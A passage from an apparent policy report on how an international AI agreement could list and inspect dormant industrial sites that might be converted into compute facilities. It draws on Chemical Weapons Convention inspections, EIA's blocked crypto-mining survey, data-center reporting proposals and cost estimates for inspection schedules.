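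The treaty is a good precedent for listing factories that have nothing to do with weapons, but not for listing idle ones. Its thresholds depend on what a site made the previous year, so a chemical plant that stops production drops off the list even if all its equipment still works. A similar rule for electricity would list a smelter while it was running and drop it after it closed, which is the opposite of what supporters of a dormant-site list want.

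States update their lists each year through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, with a deadline 90 days after the end of the year. According to the OPCW (2026), 66 states with activities to declare met that deadline for 2025, compared with 69 the year before. These declarations also cover the more dangerous chemicals.

States have declared roughly 4,000 of these other facilities in recent years, and the OPCW planned about 130 inspections of them in 2025. At that rate, inspectors would visit the average site about once every 30 years. An inspection normally lasts no more than 24 hours, and the OPCW gives at least 120 hours' notice.

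The convention has the OPCW choose sites at random, giving weight to geographical balance and to what it knows about each site. The information states provide is a weakness, because tonnage is a poor guide to how easily a plant could switch to weapon agents. A huge plant built to make one product may be less worrying than a small one that can make many. Megawatts have the same limitation. A 300 MW smelter with no building fit for servers may deserve fewer visits than a 30 MW mine, so a lottery for dormant sites should give more weight to those with short lead times.

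### The American attempt to survey miners

In January 2024, EIA tried to improve its count of cryptocurrency mines, but the attempt lasted about five weeks. Members of Congress had asked for mandatory disclosure of miners' energy use, and grid planners were worried about rapid growth in demand. On 26 January, EIA obtained emergency clearance for a compulsory survey that would have collected data on miners' electricity use every month from February to July.

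Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued on 22 February. They called the survey "sloppy government process, contrived and self-inflicted urgency, and invasive government data collection" (Baker McKenzie, 2024) and argued that revealing proprietary information would cause irreparable harm (KERA News, 2024). The council also objected that the government intended to publish sensitive business information and was threatening criminal penalties for those who refused to provide it (Disruption Banking, 2024).

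Supporters of the survey thought the public needed the information. The Sierra Club (2024), an environmental group, pointed out that mining had no reporting standards, so utilities and regulators lacked the facts they needed to understand its effects.

On 23 February a judge blocked the survey for 14 days, and the two sides settled on 1 March. EIA agreed to withdraw the survey and destroy the answers it had received, according to NCLA, the legal group that represented the plaintiffs. It also agreed to allow 60 days for public comment on any new proposal. EIA had not tried again to survey miners by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

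Federal law lets EIA demand information from companies engaged in "major energy consumption," Truthout notes. The case settled before the court gave a final ruling on the main legal question, which was whether that power covered this survey. Much of the complaint was about the emergency procedure. A government preparing for an AI agreement could avoid that problem by consulting owners first, although this would take longer.

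### New surveys of data centers

EIA has been more cautious with data centers. In March 2026 it began three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies that operate data centers (EIA, 2026). It asked each company to describe only one of its sites. The agency told two senators that it planned to follow the pilots with a mandatory survey, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026).

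On 27 November 2026, EIA proposed an annual national survey of data centers. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover those designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment and that comments are open until 26 January 2027. EIA would publish only combined figures. The notice does not make clear whether companies would have to answer.

The threshold depends on design capacity, so an emptied AI data center might still have to file, but a closed smelter would not because it was never designed for computers.

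Other American proposals set their thresholds much higher:

- PJM, the grid operator, has asked federal regulators to approve a registry of customers that use 50 MW or more at one location, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.
- A House bill would make AI data centers above 50 MW report their environmental effects every year, with confidential business information withheld from publication (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026).
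- A Senate bill released in September 2026 would add reporting on data centers, including cryptocurrency mines. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains that another part of the bill, on electricity costs, applies from 20 MW and adds together sites under common ownership, so a company could not escape it by dividing a project.

The Senate bill's status is uncertain. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says Congress passed it on 1 December, but the report also describes PJM's pending registry as already approved.

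PJM's registry would cover large customers of any kind, while the other measures concern computing. None is designed to find a smelter that has stopped using electricity.

### Who would report

The owner usually knows the most about a dormant site, including whether the transformers work and whether a buyer has visited. But the owner may be bankrupt, or may have bought the land without knowing much about its equipment. A utility or grid operator can usually say how much power the connection could carry, and it has less reason to hide a conversion that someone else is planning.

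Governments already hold some of the records. Owners of American power plants report their existing and planned generators, with expected retirement dates, to EIA every year on Form EIA-860 (EIA, 2025). Records of large industrial customers are more scattered, and utilities often keep them in private contracts.

It would make sense for the government to draft each entry from these records and have the owner correct it once a year. The utility could then confirm the usable megawatts. The owner would have little to do beyond checking the short entry's six fields and reporting changes.

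The Chemical Weapons Convention already works through national governments. Britain's national authority contacts about 350 organisations a year to collect their declarations, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. British law requires companies to provide the information and to admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), so the OPCW does not have to negotiate with each company.

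### Secrecy, stigma and security

The miners' lawsuit shows that owners may resist reporting, but a recent survey in Texas suggests that they object more to having their answers published. The governor paused approvals for large new data centers until the grid operator, ERCOT, had audited them. ERCOT then sent 461 projects more than 250 questions about their finances, ownership, and energy and water use (Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*, 2026). It promised to keep individual answers confidential.

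About 95% of the projects answered. ERCOT asked for permission to publish, but only six had agreed by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). So confidential reporting is feasible when companies have a strong reason to cooperate. These companies wanted a grid connection, but the owner of a closed smelter wants nothing from the inspectors. An agreement would therefore need penalties as well as confidentiality.

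A short entry would also contain less sensitive information than the miners were protecting, since it would leave out electricity prices, customers and profits. But foreign governments would still see the entry, and some of them have companies that compete with the owner. The treaty body could show entries only to its own inspectors and give other governments just the totals, but those governments would then find it harder to check the list.

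Owners may also fear that listing a site will make it harder to sell, though official lists of old industrial sites don't always have this effect. PNNL's *Coal Reinvestment* describes federal tax rules that identify areas where a coal plant has retired since 2010 and give larger tax credits to clean energy projects there. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a national mapping tool to help data-center developers find suitable sites on old coal land.

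But those lists offer developers money or useful information, whereas an inspection list brings only duties. An agreement limiting AI would also discourage the buyers the Federation hopes to attract. Governments could offset some of the stigma by giving listed sites the same kind of tax credit when a factory or another permitted business moves in. A clear exit condition would also help, because buyers could see how and when inspections would end.

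The security objection is about exact locations. ERCOT's managers thought data centers were reluctant to publish theirs, so they offered to print only the county. Inspectors would need the coordinates, but an agreement could give these to the treaty body in confidence and publish only the county, the type of site and an approximate size. A worker who wanted to know whether a particular mine had been declared could ask the treaty body.

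### What inspections would take

The calculations below use two list lengths: 300 sites, which is close to the upper estimate for the three kinds of site counted earlier, and 1,000 sites, which allows for other idle factories and power plants. They assume that:

- two inspectors make each visit;
- each spends one day at the site and two on travel, preparation and the report, so a visit takes six inspector-days;
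- an inspector can do 200 such days a year;
- an inspector-day costs $2,000, including travel.

The annual work is then:

Inspector-days = sites × share visited × 6

| Schedule | 300 sites | 1,000 sites | Chance that a given site gets a visit in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every site once a year | 1,800 inspector-days | 6,000 inspector-days | 100% |
| Random 20% of sites | 360 inspector-days | 1,200 inspector-days | 20% |
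| Random 3%, as for chemical plants | 54 inspector-days | 180 inspector-days | 3% |

Annual visits to 300 sites would need nine inspectors and cost about $3.6 million. Annual visits to 1,000 sites would need 30 inspectors and cost $12 million. The larger programme would be substantial by nuclear standards, since 1,000 visits would equal about a third of the IAEA's field verification activities worldwide in 2024. Sites in other countries would add to the programme.

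Filling in the forms would cost owners much less. EIA estimates that its proposed data-center survey would take 1,400 respondents 12,200 hours in total, or 8.7 hours and about $830 each. At that rate, owners of 1,000 dormant sites would together spend less than $1 million a year, and a six-field entry should take less time than the survey.

A random sample saves most of the inspectors' time but gives weaker protection. If a state converted one site, a 20% sample would include that site one year in five. If it converted three, the chance of visiting at least one would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. At the 3% rate used for chemical plants, that chance would be 9%. To detect the conversion, inspectors would also have to visit while the accelerators were there or before the owner had removed the signs of the work.

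Inspectors would also have to give short notice. Chemical plants get 120 hours, which would be enough time for an owner to truck many accelerators away, so the 24 hours in the IAEA's additional protocol would be a better model.

Emptied AI data centers would be the most expensive sites to inspect, because inspectors might have to visit 13 times a year to catch a four-week refill. At six inspector-days per visit, 20 such sites would take 20 × 13 × 6 = 1,560 inspector-days a year, almost as many as annual visits to all 300 sites on the shorter list. Continuous monitoring would probably be cheaper at these sites. Inspecting a random sample and using satellite images could cover most of the smelters and power plants.
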